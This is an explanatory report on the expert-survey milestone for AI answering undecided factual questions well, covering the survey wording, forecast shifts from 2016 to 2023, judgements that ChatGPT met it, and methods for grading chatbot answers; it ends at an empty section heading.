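# Good answers to questions with no definite correct answer: an AI milestone, its forecasts and whether it was met

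## What did the survey ask AI to do, and what would count as a good answer?

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is a series of surveys in which machine-learning researchers estimate when AI will be able to do particular tasks, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, California, has led it since 2016. One task is to give good answers to factual questions that have no definite correct answer, such as whether the thylacine (the Tasmanian tiger) is extinct. People now ask chatbots questions like that every day, but it is hard to say whether AI has reached this milestone, mainly because the surveys never defined a good answer.

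Results are available for three rounds of the survey. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes the first, which was sent in 2016 to 1,634 researchers with papers at the 2015 NIPS and ICML conferences, two of the main venues in machine learning. Of these, 352 replied (21%). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) covers the other two. The 2022 round again went to authors from those two conferences and received 738 replies (17%). The 2023 round widened the pool to six venues and received 2,778 (15%). Grace ran a fourth round in 2024 and said in AI Impacts' *FAQ* of October 2025 that its results were coming soon.

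Each respondent got four tasks, drawn at random from 32 (39 in 2023), so far fewer people judged any one task than took the survey. In 2016, 47 researchers gave estimates for this milestone. In 2023, each task received around 250 estimates, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). Half the respondents gave the number of years until a task would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible (the fixed-probabilities framing). The other half gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years (the fixed-years framing).

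### The wording

The task in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* is to answer factual questions "for which there are no definite correct answers". The answers must be "good", and both they and the questions must be in natural language, which means ordinary human language, as opposed to code. The survey gives three examples: "What causes the demographic transition?" (the shift from high to low death and birth rates), "Is the thylacine extinct?" and "How safe is seeing a chiropractor?"

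The same words and examples appear in AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) and in the 2023 task list, so a change of wording cannot explain any movement in the forecasts. Only the short label changed, from "Answer Questions Without Definite Answers" to "Answer undecided factual questions", and this report calls the task "the undecided-questions milestone". Grace and colleagues kept every task from 2016, whether or not they thought AI could already do it, so the milestone's presence on the 2023 list does not mean they judged that AI still fell short.

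The researchers forecast when the task would become "feasible", which the survey defined as the point when at least one of the labs with the most money, staff and computing power could build a system for it in under a year if it chose to. Respondents had to ignore whether any lab would choose to. The milestone can therefore be met before anyone outside a lab has seen a system that does the task. A public chatbot that does the task well shows that the milestone has been met, but one that does it badly is only weak evidence that it hasn't, because its maker may have had other priorities. The definition also leaves out cost, unlike the survey's definition of high-level machine intelligence, which requires machines to do every task "better and more cheaply" than human workers.

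Two other question-answering tasks come right before this one in AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*. Both cover "easily Googleable" questions, but one is about factoids, such as which poison an oleander contains, and the other is about factual but open-ended questions, such as when home insurance pays for a new roof. In both tasks, the AI must answer any such question "better than an expert on the relevant topic" who is allowed to use the internet.

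The undecided-questions task has harder subject matter but a much softer standard, since its answers need only be "good". The wording includes no expert to beat, no judge, and no share of questions the AI must get right, and it drops the word "any". Several other tasks on the list have an outside check, which this one lacks. The history essay must earn high grades and get past plagiarism detectors, and the synthetic voice must fool an expert listener.

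The survey's writers asked for better-than-expert answers in two other tasks, so by "good" they presumably meant something less. Most respondents who got this task couldn't make that comparison. Each was given four tasks drawn at random from 32, so about four in five of them saw neither of the other two. Grace's team did test the survey on people who talked aloud about what they took the questions to mean, as AI Impacts explains. That should catch outright misunderstandings, but respondents could still interpret "good" differently when making their forecasts.

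The tasks are also less distinct than they look. The answer to the thylacine question is easy to look up, since official lists give the species as extinct. And the number of lizard species in Great Britain, one of the factoids, is three if one counts only native species, but higher if one includes introduced wall lizards.

### Three questions without a definite answer

A factual question can lack a definite answer because the evidence does not settle it, because researchers disagree about causes, or because the question leaves a standard undefined. The survey's examples include one of each.

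The thylacine question has a true answer, because either some thylacines are alive or none are, but nobody can search every valley in Tasmania to find out. The last known captive thylacine died in a Hobart zoo in September 1936. People have kept reporting sightings since then, but nobody has produced a body or an authenticated photograph. The International Union for Conservation of Nature lists the species as extinct.

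Scientists still disagree about when the thylacine died out, and the answer depends on how far the sightings can be trusted. *Estimating the Extinction Date of the Thylacine with Mixed Certainty Data* (Carlson, Bond and Burgio, 2018) modelled physical evidence, expert-verified sightings and unconfirmed sightings as separate processes. It put the most likely extinction date at 1940, and even its most optimistic scenario had the animal extinct by 1956. *Resolving When (and Where) the Thylacine Went Extinct* (Brook, Sleightholme and colleagues, 2023) collected 1,237 reports from Tasmania and weighted them by quality. It placed extinction most probably between the 1940s and the 1970s, with a small chance that a few animals survived decades longer.

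So a good answer would say that the thylacine is almost certainly extinct, explain why this isn't certain, and note that the date of extinction is uncertain. An answer that presented scientists as split over whether the thylacine survives would be bad, because the lack of a definite answer doesn't make the possible answers equally likely.

The demographic transition is a different sort of problem. Demographers broadly agree that death rates fell, birth rates usually followed after a lag, and populations grew fast in between. They also agree that better nutrition, sanitation and medicine all helped reduce deaths, though they argue about how much each contributed. They disagree more about why people began to have fewer children.

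Tim Dyson (2010), in *Population and Development*, treats falling mortality as the underlying cause, because families eventually have fewer children when more of them survive. Oded Galor (2012), in *The Demographic Transition*, thinks this cannot have been the main trigger, partly because deaths in western Europe began to fall so long before births did. He proposes instead the rising demand for skilled labour, which gave parents a reason to have fewer children and school them for longer. A third explanation is the spread of ideas. Coale and Watkins (1986), in *The Decline of Fertility in Europe*, reported that births began to fall in provinces at very different levels of economic development, and that the declines often followed boundaries of language and culture. Brown and Guinnane (2007), in *Regions and Time in the European Fertility Transition*, replied that the provinces were too large,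 and the statistical methods too weak, to show that economic causes mattered little.

France is awkward for nearly everyone. Births there were falling by the late eighteenth century, well before the country industrialised.

A good answer to this question has to treat the fall in deaths separately from the fall in births, since the evidence on the two is so different. It has to present the main explanations and give some of the reasons for and against each. It would be wrong to name a single cause as if the question were settled, since no single conclusion can be called almost certain, unlike with the thylacine. A bare list of six factors would be nearly as unhelpful, because it wouldn't show that some of them are competing explanations.

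The chiropractor question is hard to answer partly because it is vague. Someone who knew all the risks would still have to decide how small a risk counts as safe, and whether to compare the visit with painkillers, physiotherapy or doing nothing. "Seeing a chiropractor" could also mean gentle work on the lower back or a rapid thrust to the neck, and the serious concerns are mostly about the neck.

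It is well established that soreness and stiffness after spinal manipulation are common and usually pass within a day or two, and that serious harm is rare. *A Retrospective Analysis of the Incidence of Severe Adverse Events Among Recipients of Chiropractic Spinal Manipulative Therapy* (Chu, Trager and colleagues, 2023) reviewed records of nearly a million sessions in Hong Kong and found two severe events, both rib fractures. Counts like this can miss harm that appears after the patient has gone home, and even a million sessions is a small sample for an event as rare as the one people fear most.

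That event is a tear in the wall of a neck artery, which can lead to a stroke. Doctors have found such tears in patients who had recently had their necks manipulated. But a tear can itself cause neck pain, and people see chiropractors for neck pain, so the tear may have come before the visit. Cassidy, Boyle and colleagues (2008) tested this idea on 818 strokes in Ontario in *Risk of Vertebrobasilar Stroke and Chiropractic Care*. Patients under 45 were about three times as likely as comparable people to have seen a chiropractor shortly before the stroke, and about three times as likely to have seen a family doctor. Family doctors do not generally manipulate necks, so the researchers concluded that patients were probably seeking help for a tear they already had. In *Cervical Arterial Dissections and Association with Cervical Manipulative Therapy*, a statement for the American Heart Association,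 Biller, Sacco and colleagues (2014) did not regard causation as established but still advised practitioners to tell patients about the association before treating the neck.

A good answer would list common and rare harms separately, with rough frequencies. It would distinguish the neck from the back, explain why the stroke evidence is hard to interpret, and state what the risk is weighed against. It can then leave the reader to decide whether that is safe enough.

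### How good is "good"?

On a lenient reading, an answer is good if it is fluent, on topic and informative, so that an ordinary reader comes away knowing more than before. A middle reading adds that the claims must be true and that the answer must admit to uncertainty where there is some. On a strict reading the answer must also be faithful to the balance of the evidence and as good as one that a specialist would write. The gap between these is wide. Take an invented answer to the chiropractor question:

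> Chiropractic treatment is generally safe for most people. The most common side effects are soreness and stiffness, which usually pass within a day or two. Strokes after neck manipulation are rare, and a large Canadian study found no higher risk of them after visits to a chiropractor than after visits to a family doctor. If you have concerns, it's best to speak to your doctor first.

This answer easily passes the lenient reading because it is clear and calm and cites research. It also does fairly well on the middle reading, since each sentence is defensible on its own, although "generally safe" leaves open what counts as safe.

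A specialist would still object, because the answer gives the Canadian comparison without the reasoning needed to interpret it. A reader could easily conclude that neck manipulation has been shown not to cause strokes. Cassidy and colleagues offered a good explanation for the association, but such data cannot rule out that manipulation occasionally triggers a stroke. The answer also never tells a patient with a bad back that the stroke concern is about neck manipulation, or that sudden, unusual neck pain or headache can be a sign of a tear, which is perhaps the one fact here that could save someone's life. On the strict reading, the answer fails because of these omissions, although a marker checking each sentence for false statements would find almost nothing to mark down.

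The middle reading seems closest to the survey's wording. The lenient one is too weak, because the questions are explicitly "factual" and a fluent falsehood is not a good answer to a factual question. The strict one adds a comparison with experts that the writers included in the two neighbouring tasks but left out of this one. The text doesn't rule out either, though, and a researcher with the strict reading in mind had good reason to forecast a later date than one with the lenient reading.

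The strict reading is also difficult because specialists disagree. Dyson and Galor would write different paragraphs on the demographic transition, and an AI that reproduced one's view perfectly would disappoint the other. For questions like this, "as good as a specialist's" has to mean an answer that specialists on both sides would accept as a fair account of the dispute. That may well be harder than writing as one of them would, since experts engaged in a dispute don't always describe it fairly themselves.

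## When did researchers expect it, and why did the date move?

In 2016, researchers estimated a 50% chance that AI would give good answers to questions with no definite correct answer by 2026. By the summer of 2022, the typical answer had moved to 2032. In October 2023, eleven months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, it was 2028 or earlier. The 2022 date is a simple median, while the other two come from a more elaborate average, so the three aren't perfectly comparable, but it's clear enough that the date moved later and then earlier.

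### Two ways of asking, two sets of answers

AI Impacts published the median answers from 2016 separately for each framing. Respondents who had to name years gave the milestone a 10% chance of being feasible in 4 years, a 50% chance in 10 years and a 90% chance in 17.5 years. Respondents who had to name probabilities gave it 40% within 10 years, 70% within 20 years and 90% within 50 years.

Answers to both questions are points on the same probability curve, so they should agree. They are close at ten years (50% and 40%) but diverge after that. One group gave the milestone a 90% chance of being met within 17.5 years, while the other gave it a 90% chance within 50 years.

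The same thing happened with other tasks. For fifteen of the 32, the fixed-probabilities median for a 50% chance was exactly ten years. The fixed-years group's median chance at ten years was below 50% for seven of those tasks, exactly 50% for five and above 50% for three, which is only a mild lean towards later dates. The lean is obvious at twenty years, when the fixed-probabilities medians had reached 90% for all fifteen tasks and the fixed-years medians for only two. So for tasks like these, the framing has less effect on the 50% date, which people usually quote, than on how long researchers thought AI might keep failing. For more distant events, it shifts the 50% date as well. In 2023, Grace and colleagues got 17 years for high-level machine intelligence with the fixed-probabilities framing and 34 with the fixed-years framing.

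Nobody has established why this happens. One plausible reason is that the numbers in the question act as hints. Asking about the next 50 years can lead people to imagine AI still failing decades from now, while asking when they would be 90% sure doesn't. Such hints would most affect people without a settled view, and few respondents probably had one on when AI would reach this milestone.

Forecasting researchers had documented the gap between the two framings before, but Grace and colleagues found no clear guidance on which one gives more accurate predictions, so they gave the two equal weight. They still didn't know which was more accurate when they wrote up the 2023 round.

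### From three answers to one date

To combine the framings, the team first turned each person's three answers into a full curve. They used the gamma distribution, a family of curves that start at zero and usually have a long tail to the right. Two numbers fix the curve: a shape k and a scale θ, which is in years. The chance that the task is feasible within t years is

F(t) = (1/Γ(k)) ∫ u^(k−1) e^(−u) du, with u running from 0 to t/θ,

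where Γ(k) is a constant that makes the total chance 100%. A larger θ stretches the curve over more years. A larger k keeps the chance near zero for longer at the start.

For each respondent, the team chose the k and θ that minimized the squared gaps between the stated probabilities and the curve. They then averaged everyone's curves year by year and looked for the year in which the average reached 50%.

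A hypothetical respondent, Ana, gives 4, 10 and 17.5 years as the times by which the probability reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. Her best-fitting curve has a shape of about 3.6 and a scale of about 3.0 years. It gives probabilities of 8%, 52% and 88% at those times and reaches 50% at about 9.8 years. Ben, also hypothetical, got the fixed-years framing and answers 40%, 70% and 90%. His curve has a shape of about 1 and a scale of about 18 years, and reaches 50% at about 12.7 years.

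| Chance of being feasible within | 4 years | 10 years | 17.5 years | 20 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's curve | 8% | 52% | 88% | 93% | over 99% |
| Ben's curve | 20% | 42% | 62% | 67% | 94% |
| Average | 14% | 47% | 75% | 80% | 97% |

The average reaches 50% at about 10.6 years, slightly sooner than the midpoint of Ana's and Ben's own dates, because Ana's curve is rising faster at that stage. The real calculation used 47 respondents instead of two. Grace and colleagues report a 50% point of 10 years, which gives 2026.

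Saying that the 50% point was 2026 is a much weaker claim than saying that researchers expected the milestone in 2026. The average of Ana's and Ben's curves gives about a 27% chance that the milestone is met within six and a half years, by the end of 2022, and a 20% chance that it is still unmet after twenty years.

Using the 2023 data, Tom Adamczewski (2024) found in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that the aggregate barely changed when he replaced the fitted curves with ones that pass exactly through all three of each respondent's points. The original curves have only two adjustable numbers, so they generally can't do this. More than 15% of the individual fits were extremely poor. In the bad cases, the curve matched two of the respondent's points and missed the third, which was always the 10% or 90% point.

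The choice of average matters more. For the survey's questions about human-level AI, Adamczewski got noticeably different results when he took the median of the curves at each year instead of the mean, though he had very little confidence that the median was better. He didn't report this comparison for the milestone on questions with no definite correct answer.

The fixed-years framing also has a drawback for a task that may be close, because its earliest date is ten years away. Someone who answers 95% at ten years might expect success next year or in year seven, so the fitted date is a guess. This was tolerable in 2016, when the typical answer at ten years was 40%, but it is a bigger problem after 2022, when a researcher could reasonably have thought the task was months away or already done.

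### Why did 2026 become 2032?

AI Impacts accepted responses to the 2022 survey from 12 June to 3 August. ChatGPT came out that November, so none of the respondents had used it when they answered.

In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the writer Scott Alexander gives 2032 as the 2022 survey's date for this milestone. His dates for the 2016 survey match the simple fixed-probabilities medians, not the aggregates. For writing a bestseller, for instance, he gives 2046, or 30 years out, where the aggregate was 33 years. His 2032 is therefore almost certainly a simple median too, and should be compared with the 2016 median of ten years. On that comparison, the typical respondent's forecast was ten years in both surveys.

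Alexander thinks this is because respondents mostly pick a number of years that sounds right for a problem of that difficulty, such as three for something easy and five to ten for something moderately hard, rather than working out a date. The same number sounds right whenever they are asked. He likens this to Platt's Law, the observation that forecasts of transformative AI always land about thirty years ahead. If respondents behaved exactly like this, every date would have slipped by six years between the surveys, and if they had stuck to their predictions, no date would have moved. The median slip across the 32 tasks was three years, which Alexander reads as halfway between the two.

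The date for the undecided-questions milestone slipped by exactly six years, which fits his account, but most similar tasks don't fit it. Of the fifteen tasks with a ten-year median in 2016, only three still had one in 2022: this one, learning a random computer game and winning a street race with a two-legged robot. Eight had dropped to five years, so their dates hardly moved (from 2026 to 2027). One of the eight was answering open-ended questions that are easy to look up. The aggregate forecasts for that task and this one were almost level in 2016, at 9.8 and 10 years, but were five years apart by 2022.

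A habit of saying "ten years" can't explain the difference between the two tasks on its own, since it should have affected both. But the popularity of five and ten suggests that respondents were choosing round numbers. When they do, a modest shift in opinion can move the median from ten years to five or leave it unchanged.

Small samples make this worse. The ten-year median from 2016 comes only from respondents who got the fixed-probabilities framing, about half of the 47. With 23 people, a 95% confidence interval for the median runs from the seventh-lowest answer to the seventh-highest, roughly the middle half of the group. The 2022 sample was probably a little less than twice as big. Chance could easily account for a difference of a few years between this task and its neighbour. But Grace and colleagues compared forecasts for 18 tasks with those from 2016 and found that 15 had moved later.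 Chance can't account for that general shift, because random errors would have moved as many dates earlier as later.

The respondents were also mostly different people. Alexander counts 45 repeat participants among about 740. Each person saw only a few tasks, so perhaps six of the 45 forecast this milestone both times, far too few to show whether individuals changed their minds. In 2022 AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 authors, more than twice as many as in 2016, even after setting aside a random half for another survey. The newcomers may have been more cautious about language, or may have had different specialities. There's no direct evidence for either explanation, and both would have to account for why they were so much less cautious about the neighbouring task.

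Another possible cause is the decision to keep every task from 2016, even those that AI might already have achieved. People who see a task on a survey about the future tend to assume that it hasn't been achieved yet. Alexander's best example is poker. Respondents in 2022 gave AI until 2027 to play well enough to win the World Series of Poker, although a system had beaten top professionals in 2019. But he argues that if finished tasks had confused people, they should have done better on tasks that were unfinished but close, and they didn't. For five tasks that he counts as having fallen to ChatGPT a few months later, the median forecasts ranged from four to ten years. This milestone had the longest of the five, at ten years. Including finished tasks may therefore have made some forecasts too late, but it doesn't explain this one well.

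Respondents in 2022 may also have had a stricter standard for "good" in mind. In 2016, a machine that could write a coherent paragraph about the demographic transition would have been remarkable. By 2022, language models could do that easily, but many respondents had seen them write fluent paragraphs full of false statements, and the hard part was getting the evidence right. This would explain why the forecasts for the two tasks diverged, since a model can copy the answer to a question that is easy to look up but not to an undecided one. The survey didn't ask people for their reasons, so this is a guess, but it explains more here than the constant-distance theory does.

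No survey from the intervening years helps to choose between these explanations. Baobao Zhang and colleagues ran a follow-up in 2019, but they changed many of the questions, and AI Impacts warns that much of their data is not directly comparable. That warning is worth taking seriously because changes in framing affect the answers considerably.

### The drop in 2023

In the next round, in October 2023, the answers shifted a lot in the other direction. Grace and colleagues compared the answers of people who got the fixed-probabilities framing in 2022 and 2023, using trimmed means, which leave out the most extreme answers. Trimming is essential because the team recorded "never" as 100 million years in 2023, and one such answer would dominate an ordinary mean.

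The trimmed mean forecast for a 50% chance of reaching the undecided-questions milestone fell by 5.0 years (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 8.9 years, p = 0.026). Among the 32 tasks, only the forecast for the bestselling novel fell further, by 6.1 years. These drops seem to be in years remaining rather than calendar dates. If so, the expected date moved a little under four years earlier, because about 15 months passed between the surveys.

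Seven of the 32 tasks had p-values under 0.05, where chance alone would produce one or two, so researchers did become more optimistic about some tasks. It's harder to be sure that the drop for any particular task is real, because none has a p-value below about 0.0016, the threshold under a strict correction for running 32 tests.

The change in who took part doesn't explain the drop. For this milestone, the 50% dates from authors at the newly added venues and authors at the original two conferences were only 0.15 years apart.

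ChatGPT is probably the main reason for the drop. Respondents had spent nearly a year with a system that would answer all three of the survey's example questions in seconds. But some of the drop may be a correction of the 2022 result, which was strangely late compared with the neighbouring task. If that was partly due to chance in the sample, a new sample would have given an earlier date even without ChatGPT. The neighbouring task's date moved earlier by only 2.3 years, so the gap between the two shrank.

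The aggregate forecast, which includes both framings, also moved earlier. On Grace and colleagues' chart, which is ordered by date, the milestone comes before building a payment-processing website, which was given a 50% chance by 2028. The forecast for this milestone was therefore 2028 at the latest, or no more than about five years away. So by 2023 respondents were no longer giving the same number of years, which is further evidence against Alexander's theory as a complete explanation.

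Still, the chart has eleven tasks ahead of this one. Anyone who thought ChatGPT already gave good answers could have written "0 years", but few seem to have done so. Some may have assumed that a survey wouldn't ask about something AI could already do. That might also explain why winning at poker was only fifth on the list, four years after AI had beaten the professionals. Others had presumably tried ChatGPT and thought its answers weren't good enough.

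## Who has judged that chatbots met the bar, and on what grounds?

In the first half of 2023, at least two people, Patrick Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, and Alexander, judged which of the 32 tasks from the 2016 survey AI could do. Both judged that AI had reached the undecided-questions milestone, and Alexander dated this to 2022. But they had compared notes, so their judgments are weaker evidence than two independent ones would be.

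### Levermore's scoring

Levermore, of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, judged that AI had done 10 of the 32 tasks by February 2023, including this milestone, which his results table shortens to "Answer unanswered questions well". His 90% confidence interval was 7 to 15 tasks, so he thought several of his rulings could easily be wrong. He gave his reasons for each ruling in a separate appendix.

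Levermore counted a task as done if an AI model had passed it and somebody had made that public. The researchers had forecast feasibility, which allows a lab up to a year to build the system, so he treated anything done by February 2023 as feasible by February 2022. He then compared his rulings with the chances the researchers had given for that date, five and a half years after the survey.

This rule is stricter than "feasible" because it excludes systems that labs have kept secret and tasks that a lab could do within a year but hasn't attempted. Levermore thought Angry Birds was mostly in the second group, since no lab seemed to have seriously tried to beat the best humans at it. His total of ten is therefore probably too low. The rule's strictness doesn't affect his ruling on this milestone, since ChatGPT was public. It's open to doubt whether ChatGPT's answers were good, and the rule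 doesn't help decide that.

Another of Levermore's rulings gives a clue to what he meant by "good". One task in the survey was to write a history essay that would earn high grades, on a question such as "How did the whaling industry affect the industrial revolution?" Levermore marked it false. He couldn't find an essay written entirely by ChatGPT that had earned high marks, and one teacher had given two of its history essays 9 out of 20 or lower. A reader then had ChatGPT answer the whaling question and sent the result to a history teacher, who gave it 5 out of 9, a strong pass for a British pupil aged 14 to 16.

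The whaling question, much like the question of what causes the demographic transition, has no definite correct answer. The difference is that the essay task requires high grades, while this one requires only good answers. So Levermore seems to have counted as "good" some answers that wouldn't earn top marks at school. That's a fair reading of the word, but such answers would be far below what a specialist would write.

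Readers questioned his rulings on translation, transcription, StarCraft, Python, sorting lists, school essays and explaining moves in games, and he changed two of them. Nobody questioned his ruling on this milestone. Perhaps everyone agreed with it, but it's also hard to dispute that an answer is "good" when nobody has said what that means. The other tasks gave readers more to argue from, such as player rankings in StarCraft and error rates in transcription.

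Levermore measured the researchers' accuracy with a Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability given to each event and its outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. The researchers got 0.21, which Levermore revised from 0.19 on 3 March after changing his rulings on StarCraft and on explaining moves. The score got worse when he made every forecast 1.5 times later or 1.5 times sooner, so he concluded that the researchers had been fairly accurate overall.

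If Levermore's ruling on this milestone is right, the forecasters weren't accurate here. They had given it a 10% chance at four years and 50% at ten. Levermore always used the figure for the latest earlier date, so he scored them as saying 10% at five and a half years. The penalty for that is (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81, the joint worst on the list. A straight line between the two figures would give 20% and a penalty of 0.64, still bad. If he had marked the milestone false, the penalty would have been 0.01 and the overall score would have returned to 0.19, so his judgement about one vague word changes the score as much as his whole revision did.

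### Alexander's date and his judges

Alexander writes that he graded the list "as best I can", but he also mentions three judges. All three agreed that AI had met the poker milestone, and the judges also ruled that ChatGPT satisfied five new ones. For the milestone on questions with no definite correct answer, he gives a date and a system but no reasons. He doesn't name the judges or say whether they were unanimous, which questions they put to ChatGPT, how many answers they read, or what they counted as good.

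The other four milestones in the group of five suggest that the judges were generous. Alexander doesn't list the five, but the forecasts he quotes for them match this milestone, the two about easily Googleable questions, explaining moves in a computer game, and learning to sort lists much longer than any in the training data. It is surprising to credit ChatGPT with sorting. Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Impacts, a co-author of the 2022 and 2023 surveys, felt strongly that language models shouldn't count for that milestone, and Levermore based his own ruling on a different kind of program.

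Alexander's and Levermore's descriptions of the undecided-questions milestone also leave out the word "factual". These are only labels, and the judges may well have had the full wording. But a judge without that word would more easily pass an answer that is fluent and wrong.

The two men's lists are nearly the same and mostly reflect one set of judgements. Alexander was already working on a similar project when Levermore published, and he wrote to question several of Levermore's rulings. After Levermore replied, Alexander said he now agreed with all of them, though he was still unsure about translation. His article counts Levermore's ten tasks plus writing a school essay, which Levermore had by then accepted Microsoft's Bing chatbot could do.

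If Alexander's date is right, the 2016 forecast was good, at only four years too late. The 2022 forecast was much worse, at ten years too late, even though ChatGPT came out less than four months after the survey closed. The 2022 respondents did even worse under the survey's own definition, which counts a task as feasible if a lab could build a system to do it within a year. If ChatGPT's answers were good enough, the task was already feasible when they took the survey, and the correct answer was zero years.

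This comparison doesn't depend much on the exact date. If ChatGPT's answers weren't good enough but those of a 2024 model were, the 2016 forecast would be off by two years and the 2022 forecast by eight.

The ten years from the 2016 survey ended in the summer of 2026. If the milestone was feasible in 2023, it still is, so only people who reject the 2023 verdicts and think ChatGPT fell short need a new one. They need it because Levermore and Alexander judged systems that are now several years old. Levermore said in 2023 that he would probably update his scoring in a year.

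### What the survey's authors and respondents thought

Those who wrote the milestone are best placed to judge whether it was met. AI Impacts republished Levermore's scoring, but under his name. When Grace and colleagues discuss whether their respondents are good forecasters, they cite the wide disagreement between answers and the effects of framing, rather than a tally of which tasks AI has since done.

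The survey's respondents are sometimes a better guide to opinion in the field than two bloggers, and in October 2023 they still thought it would be years before the milestone had a 50% chance of being met. That doesn't necessarily mean the field had judged that ChatGPT failed to meet it.

But nobody asked the respondents whether chatbots had already met the bar, and the fixed-years framing gave half of them no way to answer "already done". The average also doesn't show how opinion was split. If four in ten respondents thought the task was done, and the rest had the same curve as Ana, the hypothetical respondent whose 50% point was just under ten years away, the average would still take about five and a half years to reach 50%.

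Some respondents presumably read "good" more strictly than Levermore did, and others were probably confused. In 2023, 206 of about 2,750 respondents gave probabilities that fell as the years went by, which is impossible, so Grace and colleagues threw out 555 answers. Those answers can't have affected the forecast, but they show how easily people misread the questions. Answers based on a misreading would have stayed in if the numbers were possible.

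Many respondents may not have thought much about this milestone. Only 7.6% said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive, and people who haven't considered that broader question are unlikely to have a careful view on one of 39 narrower tasks. In 2022, respondents also gave future dates for tasks AI had already done, including poker. They typically expected AI to need three more years to write simple Python code such as a sorting algorithm, a milestone Alexander dates to 2021.

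The 2023 forecast is some evidence that researchers didn't all think the milestone had obviously been met, because if nearly all of them had, the forecast date would have been much closer to 2023. It can't show that ChatGPT's answers were bad.

### Ruling on the wording piece by piece

Katja Grace has shown a better way to settle a milestone, by checking each part of its wording in turn. She did this for a milestone in the 2016 survey, which asked when AI would outperform professional game testers on all Atari games without game-specific knowledge. In 2020, the AI lab DeepMind announced that its program Agent57 had beaten a human baseline on 57 Atari games.

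For at least 49 of the games, the baseline came from professional game testers. On a reasonable interpretation, the program didn't seem to use knowledge specific to any game. The "all Atari games" requirement was harder, because there are hundreds of them. But researchers had chosen fifty of the 57 games more or less at random from a longer list, so success on those suggested that a lab could manage the rest within a year. Grace looked for other problems, found none, and concluded that the task was more likely than not feasible.

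Levermore and Alexander both listed this task as not done three years later. This may be mainly because they looked for a system that had done it, while Grace asked whether a lab could build one. Alexander's description also mentions "the best human Atari players", who are presumably harder to beat than game testers. Because Grace gave her reasons, readers can see where the others might disagree with her, but they can't do this with the ruling of Alexander's judges.

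AI Impacts' *Concrete AI tasks for forecasting* calls the survey's tasks "relatively well specified", and many of them are. The first, translating a newly discovered language, specifies whom the AI must match (a team of human experts) and what material it may use (a single document in both languages). The undecided-questions milestone sets fewer conditions, but a claim that it was met can be checked against them in the same way.

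Take natural language first. ChatGPT accepts ordinary questions and replies in ordinary prose, so it passes that part easily.

The milestone's questions have to be factual and have no definite correct answer, and ChatGPT will attempt almost any of them. But there's no equivalent of the fifty randomly chosen games. The survey gives three examples, and a judge who tries only those learns little about how ChatGPT would handle, say, a question about the causes of the Bronze Age collapse. A judge who makes up more questions may pick ones that suit the conclusion they already favour. A fair ruling needs a sample drawn by someone else and a pass mark, which the judge would have to choose.

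Counting what was feasible makes the milestone easier to meet. A ruling about late 2022 depends less on ChatGPT's own answers than on what a leading lab could have built within the following year. OpenAI released GPT-4, a more capable model, in March 2023, so a judge who found ChatGPT too unreliable could still date the milestone to 2022 if GPT-4's answers were good enough.

The remaining question is whether the answers were "good", and this task has no standard for that comparable to the testers' scores in the Atari task. ChatGPT met the lenient reading on the day it came out. Whether it met the middle reading depends on how often it got facts wrong or sounded more certain than the evidence allowed. Measuring that would require checking many answers, and Alexander reports no such check. The strict reading would also require specialists to read them.

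## What do tests of chatbot answers show?

Nobody seems to have built a test for this milestone, so the evidence comes from related tasks, such as answering patients' questions, explaining the news and describing political disputes. Chatbots do well on many of these tasks and have beaten doctors on some. They do less well at sounding only as sure as the evidence allows, which is the skill that questions with no definite correct answer most require.

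### Grading without an answer key

The simplest method is to show people two answers to the same question and ask which is better. A tie counts as half a win, so a model whose answers win 55% of the comparisons and tie in 10% scores 60%. The score depends heavily on which answers the model's are compared with, since a poor answer can still beat a worse one. People who don't know the subject may also miss errors and favor answers that are longer, warmer or more polished.

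In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, participants also found answers more empathic when they believed a physician had written them, whoever the real author was. But authorship is hard to hide. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* compared ChatGPT with physicians on questions about medicines, and evaluators at three levels of expertise recognised ChatGPT's answers at least 98.6% of the time. ChatGPT's answers had a median length of 186 words, against 77 for the physicians', but the physicians still did better, so length isn't always an advantage.

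Experts can instead write a rubric, a list of things that a good answer should or shouldn't contain. Each item carries positive or negative points, as *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains. For a question about the thylacine, a zoologist might give 5 points for saying that the species is almost certainly extinct, 3 for explaining why this isn't certain and 2 for noting that the extinction date is disputed. The zoologist might also subtract 4 points for citing an invented study. An answer that says the species is almost certainly extinct and notes the disputed date, but cites an invented study, would get 5 + 2 − 4 = 3 points out of 10.

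Long answers tend to score well on rubrics because they can cover more of the items. A rubric also reflects its writer's opinions, which is a problem when experts disagree. *An Expert-grounded benchmark of General Purpose LLMs in LCA* (2025) covers a field with this problem, life-cycle assessment, which measures a product's environmental impact from manufacture to disposal. Experts in the field haven't reached a consensus on some topics. Few of the answers had more than one or two reviewers, so the researchers couldn't reliably measure how much the experts agreed.

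Another method splits an answer into separate claims and checks each one against sources. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a large collection of human preferences between long-form answers, does this with a tool called VeriScore. These checks catch invented facts but miss omissions like those in the sample answer about chiropractors.

Experts are expensive, so researchers often use another language model to grade answers. According to *Judging Against the Reference* (2026), earlier studies found that these AI graders favour long and well-formatted answers, answers from their own family of models, and answers that express no uncertainty. The last bias is especially bad for questions with no definite correct answer, because a grader that has it may score "the thylacine is extinct" above the more accurate "almost certainly extinct".

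*ResearchQA* (2025), which takes scholarly questions and rubrics from survey articles in 75 fields, found that AI graders' preferences were closer to experts' when the graders had a rubric to follow. Experts agreed with each other about 84% of the time, which the researchers treat as the upper limit for an AI grader's agreement with experts.

### A system from before ChatGPT

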